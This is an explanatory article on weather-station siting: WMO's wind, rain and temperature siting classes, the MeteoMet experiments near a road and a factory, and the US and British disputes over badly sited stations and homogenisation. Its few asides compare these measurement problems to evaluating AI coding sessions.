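The choice of 60 metres makes little difference. WMO considers anything from 40 to 80 metres acceptable, and over that range the result varies only from 5.6 to 5.8 m/s. The roughness estimate matters more. Choosing the next smoother category in WMO's table (0.1 m) would give 5.3 m/s, and choosing the next rougher one (0.5 m) would give 6.1 m/s.

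One way to estimate roughness is to inspect the land out to 2 kilometres, treating each 30° of the compass separately. WMO prefers to use about a year of the station's own records, because rough ground makes the wind more variable. If *s* is the standard deviation of the wind speed, then for unsmoothed readings

*s* / *U* = 0.88 / ln(*z* / *z*₀ᵤ)

At 10 metres this ratio is about 15% over grassland and 24% over high crops. An observer who finds a ratio near 24% in southerly winds above 4 m/s can infer that the ground to the south has a roughness length of about 0.25 m. The scatter in the sensor's readings, which averaging would normally remove, thus helps to correct the sensor's bias.

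A taller mast can make the calculation unnecessary. WMO suggests a height of about 13 m where the roughness length is 0.1 m, and 19 m where it is 0.5 m. At those heights the formula changes the reading by less than 1%, because the extra height offsets the drag of the ground.

The full formula has two more factors, which both equal 1 for a free-standing mast on flat land. One corrects for large objects that distort the flow, such as a ship or an offshore platform, and engineers can measure it with a model in a wind tunnel. The other corrects for hills. Wind speeds up over a hilltop, so a station there needs a factor below 1 for its readings to represent the surrounding area.

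WMO limits the correction method to reasonably level sites with a roughness length of no more than 0.5 m. It also rules out correcting a station in a deep valley where the wind is mostly cold air draining downhill. Such readings may be useful for a local forecast but have hardly any relation to the regional wind. When observers correct their readings, WMO asks them to publish both the original and the adjusted figures.

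### Why nearby obstacles rule out a correction

Wind readings need no correction for obstacles that are more than 30 times their own height away from the sensor. WMO permits obstacles at 20 to 30 times their height, and in some cases at 10 to 20 times, if the observer takes special care. When an obstacle is closer than 20 times its height, the uncorrected wind speed can be wrong by up to 25%, and at about 10 times its height, the sensor may sometimes show the opposite wind direction.

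The wakes of distant obstacles spread and mix before they reach the sensor. Scattered trees and farm buildings then act much like rough ground, and one roughness length for each wind direction can describe their combined drag. If a sensor always reads 25% low in a west wind, an observer can correct a reading of 6 m/s to 8 m/s.

Nearer the obstacle, the reading depends on many more details. A TNO report from the Netherlands on obstacle wakes includes separate terms for the obstacle's porosity and width, the angle of the wind and the roughness of the land. A row of trees is more porous in winter than in summer, and the wind's angle keeps changing.

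Even a simple fence's effect on wind is difficult to model. In a companion to Peña's paper, Peña, Bechmann and colleagues compared several models with lidar measurements of the wind around a fence at a Danish test site. Lidar uses laser light to measure wind at a distance. Simulations of the airflow generally matched the measurements better than two simpler engineering models did. The predictions also improved when the researchers accounted for the spread of wind directions within each case instead of using only the middle direction. Ordinary weather stations don't have lidar or simulations of their surroundings.

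Wind readings taken close behind a wall may be impossible to correct. If the true wind is 8 m/s from the west and the sensor reads 1 m/s from the east, multiplying by eight gives the right speed but the wrong direction. A minute later the swirl may have changed, making the factor of eight wrong too. According to WMO, readings in the direct wake of an obstacle contain little information about the undisturbed wind.

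The AI coding session that ran out of memory before the model wrote any of its solution has the same problem. Its score of zero gives almost no information about how good the solution would have been, so evaluators cannot correct it by scaling it up. They would have to rerun the test with more memory, just as a meteorologist would have to move the mast.

Correction can still be worthwhile when moving the masts is impractical. *Correcting wind speed measurements for site obstructions* (1989) describes how researchers used mathematical models to compensate for the obstructions around each sensor at 36 stations near Memphis, Tennessee. Six of the stations belonged to an airport warning system for wind shear, a sharp change in wind over a short distance that can endanger aircraft. A sheltered station next to an open one can show a difference in wind where there is none.

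### Rain gauges need shelter

A rain gauge is an open container that usually stands with its rim between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the ground. The gauge itself obstructs the wind, so air speeds up as it passes over the rim and carries some of the drops past the opening. The loss grows with wind speed. WMO's *Measurement of Precipitation* gives a typical loss of 2 to 10% for rain and 10 to 50% for snow. Snow losses are higher because flakes are light and fall slowly.

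The best natural site for a rain gauge is often a clearing in a wood or orchard. For an unshielded gauge, class 1 requires surrounding obstacles of fairly uniform height, at a distance of two to four times their height above the rim. The tallest should be less than twice as high as the lowest, because uneven obstacles stir up the air. If the trees are 8 metres tall and the rim is 1 metre up, they should be 14 to 28 metres away. A wind sensor on a 10-metre mast there would be in class 4 at best, and in class 5 if the trees were less than 20 metres away.

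Trees can also be too close to a rain gauge. If they are between one and two times their height away, the site is class 3, which adds an uncertainty of up to 15%. If they are less than half their height away, the site is class 5, and the added uncertainty is up to 100%. The rules for rain ignore the prevailing wind direction because heavy rain often comes in storms whose winds can blow from other directions.

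Observers can also shelter a gauge from wind without using trees. WMO's reference rain gauge sits in a pit with its rim level with the ground and a grid to stop drops from splashing in. It generally catches more than any raised gauge because the wind passes over it almost undisturbed. Snow would bury a pit gauge, so the reference for snow is a raised gauge inside two eight-sided fences. Ordinary stations can fit a small windshield around the gauge.

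Most weather stations have one plot of land for all their instruments, and WMO acknowledges that the ideal clearing for a precipitation gauge is incompatible with the needs of other equipment. A wind sensor would lose more than half its accuracy in that clearing, whereas an unshielded gauge in the middle of a large open field is still class 2, with an added uncertainty of up to 5%. A windshield can bring the gauge up to class 1, so an open site with a shielded gauge is usually the better choice. The 5% figure looks too low for an unshielded gauge in snow, however.

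The open site also helps observers correct rain and snow measurements. WMO allows them to estimate how much a gauge missed from the wind speed at the gauge's rim, which they can work out from a good wind record nearby. If a gauge catches 8 mm of melted snow and the wind made it miss 20%, the true amount is 8/0.8 = 10 mm. WMO cautions that such adjustments are inexact and may increase the error, so the station should keep the original reading.

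## The five siting classes and the experiments that tested them

Few weather stations meet every clearance rule, but closing the rest would leave gaps in most networks. WMO therefore grades sites from class 1 to class 5 for air temperature, wind and rain, so that users can tell good sites from bad ones. The air temperature grade depends mainly on how close the thermometer is to buildings, paving and water, and on how much shade falls on it.

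### From a French practice to a joint standard

Leroy traces the scheme to Météo-France, the French weather service, which has graded its sites since 1998. In October 2009 Leroy chaired a WMO working group in Geneva that judged the scheme mature and considered turning it into a joint standard with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. WMO adopted it in 2010, and ISO published *Air quality — Meteorology — Siting classifications for surface observing stations on land* in 2015. Météo-France's *Note technique n° 35B* (2014) records that WMO tightened some of the French thresholds for wind and loosened some for temperature.

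WMO already had exposure rules for each instrument. It introduces the classes by asking what should be done "when these conditions are not fulfilled." It answers that compromises are unavoidable, and that recording them is more useful than implying that every station complies.

Five grades suit users with different needs better than a ban, which has a single cut-off. A climate researcher can use only classes 1 and 2, while a forecaster who needs a reading from one particular valley can accept class 4. A thermometer beside a motorway may be in class 5 for measuring the district's air temperature, but it could be the best one available for predicting ice on the road.

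WMO recommends full site descriptions as well as classes, but warns that the descriptions can become too complex for everyday use. A class reduces the description to one digit, and according to WMO, Météo-France typically needs two hours to classify a station. Météo-France also found that classifying stations made network managers pay more attention to the exposure rules, which often led to better siting.

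Each variable at a station has its own class. If someone needs a single class for the whole station, WMO allows them to use the worst one. It asks people not to rank stations by class, though it admits that the numbering makes this tempting, and critics of weather services have since ranked stations this way.

### The rules for temperature

Buildings can shade a nearby thermometer as well as warm it, and they can reflect sunlight onto its screen. Car parks and concrete heat the air above them, and ponds and irrigated fields also alter the temperature. WMO sets these limits:

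| Class | Distance from heat sources and water | Shade allowed only when the sun is no higher than | Vegetation | Uncertainty added by the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 100 m | 5° | under 10 cm | none stated |
| 2 | more than 30 m | 7° | under 10 cm | none stated |
| 3 | more than 10 m | 7° | under 25 cm | up to 1 °C |
| 4 | may be closer, but must cover less than 50% of the ground within 10 m and less than 30% within 3 m | 20° | no rule | up to 2 °C |
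| 5 | anything worse | no limit | no rule | up to 5 °C |

Classes 1 and 2 also require level ground, with a slope of less than 19°. The vegetation in classes 1 to 3 should be typical of the region, so bare ground is correct in a desert. A lake doesn't count against a station in a region full of lakes.

WMO disregards small heat sources, which makes the distances less strict. For class 1, a source matters only if it covers more than 10% of the ground within 100 metres, 5% of the ring between 10 and 30 metres, or 1% of the ground within 10 metres. A garden shed 50 metres away therefore does not count against a class 1 site. Class 2 applies the same three percentages to the ground within 30 metres, the ring between 5 and 10 metres, and the ground within 5 metres.

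Shade from hills doesn't count either. The assessor treats a slope or ridge as a natural feature of the area, and ignores it, if moving the station 500 metres wouldn't change the station's class.

Trees grow and people put up buildings, so WMO recommends a visual check every year and a complete reclassification at least every five years. The class stays fixed in between, even if someone piles up snow beside the screen for part of the winter. Sites are also classified as if the grass were mowed regularly, so one missed cut doesn't change the class.

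### Classifying an invented station

Suppose a village has a thermometer screen on a flat field, with the sensor 1.5 metres above grass kept at 8 centimetres. A brick shed with a floor area of 20 m² stands 15 metres to the north. A 600 m² car park lies to the east, with 150 m² of it between 20 and 30 metres from the screen and the rest further away. A row of trees 8 metres tall runs along the western side, 45 metres away.

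1. **Ground.** The field is level and the grass is short, so it qualifies for class 1.
2. **Heat sources, class 1.** The shed and car park cover 620 m² of the 31,400 m² within 100 metres, which is only 2%. But they cover 170 m² of the 2,510 m² in the ring between 10 and 30 metres. That is 6.8%, above the 5% limit, so the site fails.
3. **Heat sources, class 2.** The same 170 m² is 6% of the ground within 30 metres, below the 10% limit, and there is nothing closer than 10 metres. The site passes.
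4. **Shade.** Seen from the sensor, the treetops reach an angle of tan⁻¹((8 − 1.5)/45) = 8.2°. The evening sun will pass behind them while it is still above the 7° limit for classes 2 and 3. The limit for class 4 is 20°, so the site passes there.

The station is in class 4 for temperature, with an added uncertainty of up to 2 °C. It was in class 2 when the trees were 7 metres tall and the angle was just under 7°. As the trees grew, it dropped two classes at once because classes 2 and 3 have the same shade limit.

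In southern England, the extra metre of tree height would add about eight minutes of shade on a March evening, which is very unlikely to cause an error of 2 °C. A yearly check would reveal the growth, and pruning would restore the site's previous class.

Other instruments on the field would get different grades. A wind sensor on a 10-metre mast beside the screen would be in class 3, and a rain gauge without a windshield would be in class 2.

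### A road near Turin

Researchers had published very few measurements of how much a road or building warms a nearby thermometer. The European project MeteoMet set out to give WMO better evidence by studying one kind of obstacle at a time.

In the first of these experiments, described in *Metrological evaluation of the effect of the presence of a road* (2021), Coppa, Quarello and colleagues put seven masts on a grassy airfield near Turin, at 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 metres from an asphalt road. The road was 10 metres wide and carried about 2,000 vehicles a day. Every mast had a fan-ventilated thermometer, and the furthest mast stood on a class 1 site and served as the reference.

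After a year of measurements, the researchers moved all the thermometers to one spot and ran them side by side for two months. The laboratory calibration had an uncertainty of 0.005 °C, but in the field the thermometers' averages differed by up to 0.06 °C. Individual ten-minute readings sometimes differed by as much as 1.5 °C, probably because of turbulence or because one part of the equipment briefly shaded another.

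The team subtracted the average differences from the main record so that any lasting gap between two masts would come from the air, not the sensors. Even after this correction, the mast at 30 metres averaged about 0.01 °C warmer than the one at 20 metres, and the researchers suspect that the electronics it carried caused this. An AI evaluator could make a similar correction by running two supposedly identical setups before changing the memory limit on one of them.

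The road mostly affected temperatures at night. Asphalt stores more of the sun's heat than soil does and releases it after dark, when the air is often too still to carry the warmth away. At 1 metre from the road, the daily minimum averaged 0.30 °C too high and the daily maximum 0.12 °C. The effect on the minimum seemed to reach as far as 50 metres. The effect on the maximum reached about 10 metres, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no effect at all.

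WMO's figures are upper limits, so the researchers also needed to know how large the error could get. They selected nights when a wind of less than 0.5 m/s blew from the road, which left about 1,300 of 48,000 ten-minute records. They then fitted a curve to the largest differences, a method called extreme value analysis:

*P*(excess > *x*) = (1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *x* is how far a reading exceeds a high threshold, *σ* sets the scale of these excesses, and *ξ* sets how quickly large ones become rare. The researchers used the fitted curve to calculate the difference that a thermometer should exceed once a year on average. This was 1.22 ± 0.30 °C at 1 metre, and it fell to about 1 °C at 5 metres and 0.6 °C at 50 metres.

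The team estimated the once-in-a-century error at 1 metre as 1.71 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.79 °C because they were extrapolating from a single year. If *ξ* is negative, the curve has an upper limit. Every fit gave a negative value, but zero was always within the margin of error, so the experiment could not establish the largest possible error.

Coppa and colleagues did not offer the 0.3 °C as a correction for other stations. Such a correction would depend on the road's width, its traffic and the local climate, and they thought the correction's uncertainty was "basically impossible" to evaluate with present knowledge.

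### A biscuit factory in Ávila

The companion experiment took place beside a biscuit factory in Ávila, Spain. In *Metrological Evaluation of the Building Influence on Air Temperature Measurements*, Garcia Izquierdo, Coppa and colleagues (2024) kept thermometers at the same seven distances from the factory's white concrete wall for a year. The building was 6 metres tall and 200 metres wide, the wall faced roughly east, and grass grew right up to the wall.

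The factory's furnaces also had a large effect. In one clear December week, the thermometer 1 metre from the wall read up to 5 °C too warm on working days but only up to 2 °C too warm at the weekend. The effect on working days was smaller in a hot August week. To separate the building's effect from the furnaces' effect, the researchers based their main results on weekends and holidays, so those results describe an idle factory.

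In the morning the sun shone on the wall, which reflected some of the light and gradually gave off the heat it had absorbed, so the air nearby was warmer than at 100 metres. In the afternoon the building shaded the ground around the thermometers, making the air there cooler than at 100 metres.

On weekends with strong sunshine, both effects reached about 2 °C at 1 metre and 1 °C at 10 metres. At 50 metres the warming was still detectable, and the cooling was about 0.5 °C. Cloud made both effects smaller. The team also fitted curves to 20-minute averages, and the one for the warming at a distance of *d* metres was

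Δ*T* = 1.696 − 0.317 ln *d*

This gives 1.7 °C at 1 metre, 1.0 °C at 10 metres and 0.5 °C at 50 metres. Moving a thermometer from 1 to 10 metres away would remove about 0.7 °C of the error, but removing the next 0.5 °C would require moving it another 40 metres.

The researchers considered whether the afternoon cooling came from the thermometer shields, which might have been letting in less sunlight once the shadow reached them. They calculated when the shadow would cover each thermometer. On one day it reached the thermometer at 1 metre at 14:50 and the one at 20 metres at 17:50. The strongest cooling always came some time after the shadow arrived, which suggests that the shaded ground caused it by gradually losing heat.

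Morning warmth and afternoon coolness may partly cancel in a daily average, so a site judged only by its averages could look better than it is. A wall facing another way would produce a different pattern, and Garcia Izquierdo and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other orientations. They also could not measure how wind alters the effect, because the wind at Ávila was usually light and blew along the wall.

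Leeper, Kochendorfer and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied a cluster of smaller buildings with paving around them in *Impacts of Small-Scale Urban Encroachment on Air Temperature Observations*. According to Garcia Izquierdo and colleagues, they found a similar daily pattern that was weaker and came later in the day, and they could also detect it at 50 metres. Smaller figures would be expected because the buildings faced mainly north and they measured the average effect instead of the maximum.

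### Comparing the measurements with the official figures

Coppa and colleagues call WMO's 100-metre threshold "arbitrary". They also point out that WMO names the kinds of evidence it used for the 1, 2 and 5 °C figures but does not explain how it arrived at them. The figures are the same whether the obstacle is a road, a building or a pond.

Coppa and colleagues consider the official figures much too large, and compare the 5 °C for class 5 with their own result of about 1.2 °C at 1 metre. This comparison is a little unfair to WMO because it puts every site within 3 metres of an obstacle in class 5, while WMO's limits for class 4 depend on area. If the straight edge of a wide road is 1 metre from the screen, asphalt covers about 29% of the ground within 3 metres and 44% within 10 metres. Both are just low enough for class 4, where the official uncertainty is 2 °C.

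Garcia Izquierdo and colleagues likewise put their nearest thermometer in class 4 for distance, though the building's shade lowers it to class 5. Using their classes for distance alone, the results compare as follows:

| Distance | Class for distance | Official uncertainty | Road: exceeded about once a year | Idle factory: largest warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 | up to 2 °C | 1.2 °C | 2 °C |
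| 10 m | 3 | up to 1 °C | about 1 °C | 1 °C |
| 50 m | 2 | none stated | 0.6 °C | about 0.5 °C on the fitted curve |

The official figures hold up rather well as upper limits for sites close to an obstacle. The error of the thermometer by the factory wall even reached about 5 °C, the figure for class 5, on working days in December. The figures would be far too high as estimates of the usual error, since the average effect right beside the road was less than 0.2 °C.

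WMO replies, as it does for wind, that the figures indicate only an "order of magnitude". The effect of a site on temperature also depends on the weather, and a moderate wind reduces it, but WMO leaves weather out of the classes to keep them simple and fixed. It also accepts that there is less evidence for temperature than for wind, and says the figures may change as more studies are done.

Class 2 looks like the bigger problem. The WMO gives no added uncertainty for it, which a user could easily take to mean zero. Yet both experiments found occasional errors of around half a degree at 50 metres, a distance well inside class 2. These errors are several times larger than the uncertainty of a well-calibrated thermometer.

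Neither experiment can show that 100 metres is far enough, because both teams measured warming relative to the thermometer at 100 metres. If the road or factory had warmed that thermometer by 0.2 °C, every other result would have been 0.2 °C too low without anyone noticing. Coppa and colleagues extended the trend in their data to 100 metres and found no effect there within the margin of error, but their data were differences from the 100-metre thermometer, which are zero at 100 metres by definition. A proper test would need a reference thermometer much further away.

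Each experiment also tested a single obstacle on an otherwise good site. Many poor stations have a wall, a car park and long grass at once, and Coppa and colleagues accept that combined faults could bring the error closer to the official figures.

MeteoMet's researchers wanted their results to be used in revising the scheme, and Coppa and colleagues wrote in 2021 that WMO was already overhauling it. The official texts have changed slowly since then. WMO's *Provisional 2024 Edition of the Guide to Instruments and Methods of Observation* (2024) proposed no changes to the first chapter, which contains the classes, and ISO reconfirmed its own version in September 2025. WMO's *Preliminary 2026 edition of the Guide to Instruments and Methods of Observation* (2026) includes a revised first chapter, due for approval in late November 2026, but WMO describes the changes as minor.

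## Disputes over badly sited stations in the United States and Britain

Between 2007 and 2010, volunteers photographed most of the stations behind the official US temperature record. About nine in ten of those stations did not meet the standard for the two best siting classes. Many people took this to mean that the United States had warmed less than the record showed. Two research teams, one of which included the survey's organiser, tested the idea and found that poor siting had distorted the daily highs and lows but made little difference to the average trend. A similar dispute about British stations was still going on in September 2026.

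### The photographic survey

The US Historical Climatology Network is a group of about 1,220 long-running stations that government scientists use to track temperatures back to 1895. Most once had glass thermometers in a wooden shelter much like a Stevenson screen. From the mid-1980s, many switched to an electronic thermometer, the Maximum/Minimum Temperature System (MMTS), which sent readings by cable to an indoor display. The cable's length was limited, and a pavement or car park could block its route, so the new thermometers often ended up closer to buildings than the old ones had been.

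Anthony Watts, who runs the climate blog Watts Up With That?, organised the survey. *Analysis of the impacts of station exposure* (Fall, Watts and colleagues, 2011) describes how more than 650 volunteers visited stations, took photographs and filled in a form. The organisers checked the distances on satellite and aerial images. If two reviewers and the volunteer did not all agree, someone surveyed the station again. By February 2010 the project had graded 1,007 stations, 82.5% of the network.

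Volunteers rated stations using an American version of Leroy's French classes, which the US government had adopted for choosing new sites. This version was stricter than WMO's later rules in that it made no allowance for small heat sources. A narrow concrete path 8 metres from the thermometer could put a station in class 4.

Only 80 stations, or 8%, reached class 1 or 2. Another 61 were in class 5, with the thermometer next to or above a building, car park or other heat source. Most of the rest were in class 4.

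Whether the other 92% had "failed" depends on which standard is applied. Fall and colleagues note that the weather service told these stations to keep thermometers at least 100 feet (30 metres) from paving, which is roughly the limit for class 2. But Menne, Williams and Palecki (2010), in *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record*, note that the classes were stricter than the network's long-accepted standards, especially on distance from buildings, so a station that was reasonably good by the older standards could still get a mediocre grade.

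The photographs are also limited as evidence about warming, because they show where a thermometer stood in about 2008 but not when the car park beside it was built or how the site looked in 1980.

### Why the poorly sited stations had cooler maximums

Watts argued in 2009 that poor siting had probably exaggerated US warming over the previous 30 years or so. Menne and colleagues, who worked at the government's climate data centre, tested this claim before the survey was complete. They had early grades for just over 40% of the network and divided those stations into 71 good sites (classes 1 and 2) and 454 poor ones (classes 3 to 5).

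They first converted each station's readings into departures from its own average for 1971 to 2000, which removes any constant bias. They then calculated a national average from each group and measured its trend since 1980, in °C per decade:

| | Raw readings | Corrected for time of reading | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum, good sites | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Daily maximum, poor sites | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
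| Daily minimum, good sites | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Daily minimum, poor sites | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the raw readings, maximum temperatures rose only half as fast at the poor sites as at the good ones, although the photographs had suggested they would rise faster. Each trend has a standard error of about 0.1 °C per decade, but much of that comes from year-to-year weather that both groups shared, so the difference between the trends is more certain than either trend alone.

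Different thermometers explained the gap between good and poor sites. About 75% of the poor sites had the electronic type, the MMTS, against about 30% of the good ones. In a field test that Fall and colleagues cite, the MMTS recorded maximums about 0.4 °C lower and minimums about 0.2 °C higher than a thermometer in the old shelter. The gap appeared mainly in the mid and late 1980s, when about 60% of the network switched to electronic thermometers. When Menne and colleagues ignored siting and grouped the whole network by type of thermometer, they found an even larger gap. Raw maximums rose by 0.34 °C per decade at stations with the old shelters and by 0.11 °C at those with electronic thermometers.

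Stations usually got the new thermometer and moved closer to a building at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. On average, maximums fell by 0.4 °C and minimums rose by 0.3 °C, about what the instrument alone would have caused. But the change varied widely between stations, and Fall and colleagues infer that at individual sites the move mattered about as much as the instrument. An AI evaluator who changes the harness and the test machine together will have similar trouble explaining a change in score.

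The middle column of the table covers a separate problem, the time of day when observers read their thermometers. A maximum thermometer holds its highest reading until someone resets it. Suppose an observer resets it at 5 pm on Monday, when the air is still at 30 °C, and Tuesday's peak is only 24 °C. The thermometer will show 30 °C again on Tuesday evening, so Monday's heat counts twice. Many observers later switched to morning readings, which no longer counted hot afternoons twice but could count cold mornings twice. The switch made both the maximums and the minimums falsely cooler.

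Menne and colleagues concluded that there was "no evidence" that poor siting had inflated the average US trend. They suggested that this may be because a site, once it has become bad, warms at the same rate as its surroundings but from a higher starting point. They still thought siting mattered in other ways, such as in how well a station's average represents its region.

### Opposite errors in the highs and lows

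Fall and colleagues had several objections to this study. Volunteers had begun with the easiest stations to reach, so the early grades included too many stations in towns. About a third of the stations first graded as good later turned out to be poor. Because good stations were so rare, they did not think a 40% sample fully represented the country.

They repeated the analysis with the finished survey for 1979 to 2008. To test whether a difference between classes could be due to chance, they shuffled the stations' classes 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. They also paired each class 5 station, and each class 1 or 2 station, with its nearest neighbour from class 3 or 4. If the neighbours showed the same difference as the stations they were paired with, the cause was probably geography and not siting.

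The finished survey confirmed that maximums rose more slowly at poorly sited stations. It also showed that minimums rose significantly faster at class 5 stations than at the best ones, which Menne and colleagues had missed because they grouped classes 3 to 5 together. The two errors were similar in size and opposite in direction. In the fully adjusted data, the average temperature rose by about 0.32 °C per decade whichever class the researchers used.

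US climatologists calculate a day's average temperature as the midpoint of the maximum and minimum. If the errors in these are *e*max and *e*min, then

error in the average = (*e*max + *e*min) / 2

error in the daily range = *e*max − *e*min

Take a day with a true maximum of 30.0 °C and a true minimum of 16.0 °C, and apply the typical jumps from the changeover, −0.4 °C and +0.3 °C:

| | True value (°C) | Recorded value (°C) |
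|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Minimum | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| Average | 23.0 | 22.95 |
| Daily range | 14.0 | 13.3 |

The average is almost right, but the daily range is 0.7 °C too small. Trends show the same pattern. In the central and eastern states, adjusted maximums rose 0.13 °C per decade more slowly at class 5 stations than at the best stations, and minimums rose 0.11 °C per decade faster. These differences almost cancel in the average, but the trend in the daily range was 0.23 °C per decade lower.

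The cancellation was lucky, since two errors with different causes need not be the same size. It also doesn't help anyone who needs the maximum itself, for example to count dangerously hot days. The errors also affected estimates of the gap between day and night temperatures, which earlier studies had reported narrowing in the United States since about the 1950s. Fall and colleagues found the same narrowing for several decades, but at the best stations wider gaps in other periods offset it, leaving essentially no trend from 1895 to 2009. At class 5 stations the gap narrowed by about half a degree per century, even after adjustment.

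Fall and colleagues also estimated the error in the temperatures themselves by comparing stations with a computer reconstruction of past weather that did not use thermometer readings from the ground. Class 5 stations came out about 0.7 °C warmer than the best ones, but more than half of this difference was due to where in the country they were. Siting accounted for about 0.3 °C, and its effect was not statistically significant when summer and winter were tested separately. The American rules give the error for class 5 as 5 °C or more, which is clearly wrong for the typical station.

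The critics were right that, over the whole period from 1895, the average temperature in the raw data rose about twice as fast at class 5 stations as at the best ones. The century-long trends became similar only after the full adjustments, so the conclusion that siting hardly affects average warming over that period depends on whether the adjustments can be trusted.

### Comparing each station with its neighbours

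The adjustments come from homogenisation, which looks for lasting jumps at one station that its neighbours do not share. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, set out the steps that the software follows:

1. It subtracts each station's monthly temperatures from those of up to 40 neighbours. It chooses them from the nearest hundred, favouring those whose temperatures rise and fall most closely with the station's own.
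2. It searches each series of differences for sudden, lasting shifts.
3. It works out which station caused a shift by finding the one that all the affected pairs have in common.
4. It merges dates that probably belong to the same shift. If the station's history mentions a change at about that time, it uses the recorded date.
5. It estimates the size of the shift from neighbours that had no shifts of their own for two years before and after, and removes the middle estimate from the record. If the estimates are consistent with zero, it leaves the record alone.

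Suppose station A is usually 0.8 °C warmer than B and 0.3 °C warmer than C. In May 1986, A gets an electronic thermometer that lowers its maximums by 0.4 °C. A is now 0.4 °C warmer than B and 0.1 °C cooler than C, while the gap between B and C stays at 0.5 °C. Both pairs that changed include A, so the software removes the 0.4 °C drop from A's record.

This would fail if all three stations changed in the same month, and it did fail for the European networks that changed their screens at almost the same time in the nineteenth century. American stations got their electronic thermometers over several years, so when one station changed, many of its neighbours had already changed or had not yet done so.

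Critics often object that the software may spread errors instead of removing them. If nine stations in ten are poorly sited, adjusting the tenth to match its neighbours could make a good record worse. Fall and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested leaving the worst stations out of the comparisons.

Menne and colleagues had already looked for such an effect. Their table gives trends after a correction for time of day, which doesn't use neighbouring stations, and again after the remaining adjustments. Those remaining adjustments barely changed the trends at good sites, from 0.32 to 0.35 °C per decade for maximums and from 0.24 to 0.23 °C for minimums. The trends at poor sites changed much more, from 0.23 to 0.32 °C for maximums and from 0.30 to 0.25 °C for minimums. This is good evidence that the poor sites were being adjusted towards the good ones, but it isn't conclusive, because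 about a third of the "good" sites later lost that grade.

### A blind test with artificial records

Nobody knows the true temperature history of the United States, so Williams and colleagues tested the software on invented histories. Thorne used temperatures from climate models to create eight artificial versions of the US network, each with about 7,200 stations. He added errors to seven of them and withheld the details from Williams and Menne, who had developed the software, until they had finished running it.

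The software depends on 17 choices, such as how many neighbouring stations to use and how strong the evidence for a jump must be. Williams and Menne ran the standard version and 100 versions with randomly chosen settings. The range of results shows how much the choices matter.

One record had no errors and was used to test whether the software did harm by "correcting" good data. The software left the national trend almost unchanged. Another record had large errors that were as likely to be warm as cold, and the results clustered around the true trend.

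Four of the records shared a harder set of errors. Seven in ten stations received a jump within the same seven years, and the jumps were warm on average, which imitated the arrival of electronic thermometers but in the opposite direction. All the versions moved the national trend towards its true value. In one of these records, the standard version moved it more than 95% of the way.

The hardest record had about ten errors per station over a century. Most were small, many were in the same direction, and 40% were missing from the station histories. Every version still moved the trend in the right direction, but not far enough.

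Williams and colleagues explain why the software tends to correct too little. It misses small jumps, and if most jumps are in the same direction, most of the missed ones are in that direction too. Undetected jumps at neighbouring stations also distort the comparison. If a thermometer change at station A lowers its readings by 0.4 °C while its neighbours have an unnoticed drop of 0.1 °C, the software will measure a jump of only 0.3 °C.

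The researchers then ran all 101 versions on the real US data. For 1979 to 2010, the raw maximums rose by 0.11 °C per decade, and the adjusted trends ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 °C per decade. Since the software tends to correct too little, the maximums probably warmed more than the official adjusted figure. For minimums, the researchers first corrected for time of reading, which gave a trend of 0.31 °C per decade. All 101 versions lowered it, to between 0.20 and 0.29 °C. For minimums from 1900 onwards, some versions raised the raw trend and others lowered it.

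The blind design makes this much stronger evidence than a test the developers wrote themselves. Still, all the artificial errors were sudden steps that were the same in every season. A tree that slowly shades a thermometer, or a wall that warms it mostly in summer, would cause a different kind of error. Williams and colleagues recommend including seasonal errors and gradual local trends in future tests. They also say that the main limit on the software is the pattern of errors in the real data, which nobody knows.

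### The Climate Reference Network

A more direct check is to build stations that should need no adjustment. The US Climate Reference Network began in 2004 with 40 of its 114 stations. Its planners chose sites that met the strictest siting rules and seemed likely to stay undeveloped for decades. Each station has three thermometers, so a fault in one shows up as a disagreement with the other two.

For 2004 to 2008, Menne and colleagues compared national averages from this network with the adjusted averages from the older one. Over those 60 months, the two sets of averages shared more than 99% of their variation, for both maximums and minimums, and differed by 0.03 °C on average. They matched closely even when the researchers used only the poorly sited stations from the older network.

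The comparison was not fully independent. A new station has no 30-year average to measure departures from, so the researchers estimated one from older stations nearby. But the comparison mainly tested month-to-month changes, which were independent.

Five years of data also reveals little about trends. If the adjusted record contained a false warming of 0.05 °C per decade, it would have added only 0.025 °C in that time, which is less than the average difference between the networks. The reference stations provide no check on the 1980s, when most of the disputed changes happened. They will become more useful the longer they run, provided that the land around them stays undeveloped.

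### The British dispute

The American survey relied on photographs, but British critics got their grades from the Met Office, the national weather service, which began recording WMO's siting classes in its station inspections in 2014. Freedom of information requests showed that 77.9% of its sites were in classes 4 and 5 for temperature, and critics reported about 18 months later that the share had risen to 80.6%. They called these stations "junk", citing WMO's added uncertainties of up to 2 °C for class 4 and 5 °C for class 5, and said WMO's rules barred such stations from climate work.

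The Met Office acknowledges in *Weather Observation site classification* that most British screens get poor grades, class 3 or 4. It says the most common reason is shade, because the sun is often low at British latitudes.

In Edinburgh, where the midwinter sun is only about 11° high at noon, a building due south of a thermometer screen with a roof reaching 12° above the horizon would shade the screen and drop the site to class 4. The same building would never shade a screen in Cairo, where the noon sun never falls below about 36°. Winter shade in Edinburgh also has no effect on a temperature record in July.

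A station's class alone doesn't show whether a tree or a car park was the reason for it. Publishing the reason for each station's class would answer the critics better than a general statement about latitude.

The Met Office relies mainly on its own inspections, which grade each type of measurement as Excellent, Good, Satisfactory or Unsatisfactory. Inspectors check the instruments, their installation and their surroundings. A screen is Unsatisfactory for temperature if it is at the wrong height, has its door facing the wrong way or is in too much shade. Class 5 does not automatically mean Unsatisfactory. The Met Office's *In depth* adds that staff compare readings with those from nearby stations and flag suspect ones.

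A Met Office spokesperson told the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback that when a site falls below the Met Office's standard, it can repair the site, keep it open but leave its readings out of national records, or close it (*No, the UK Met Office is not fabricating climate data*). Science Feedback also found no rule in the WMO's guidance against using class 5 stations for climate work.

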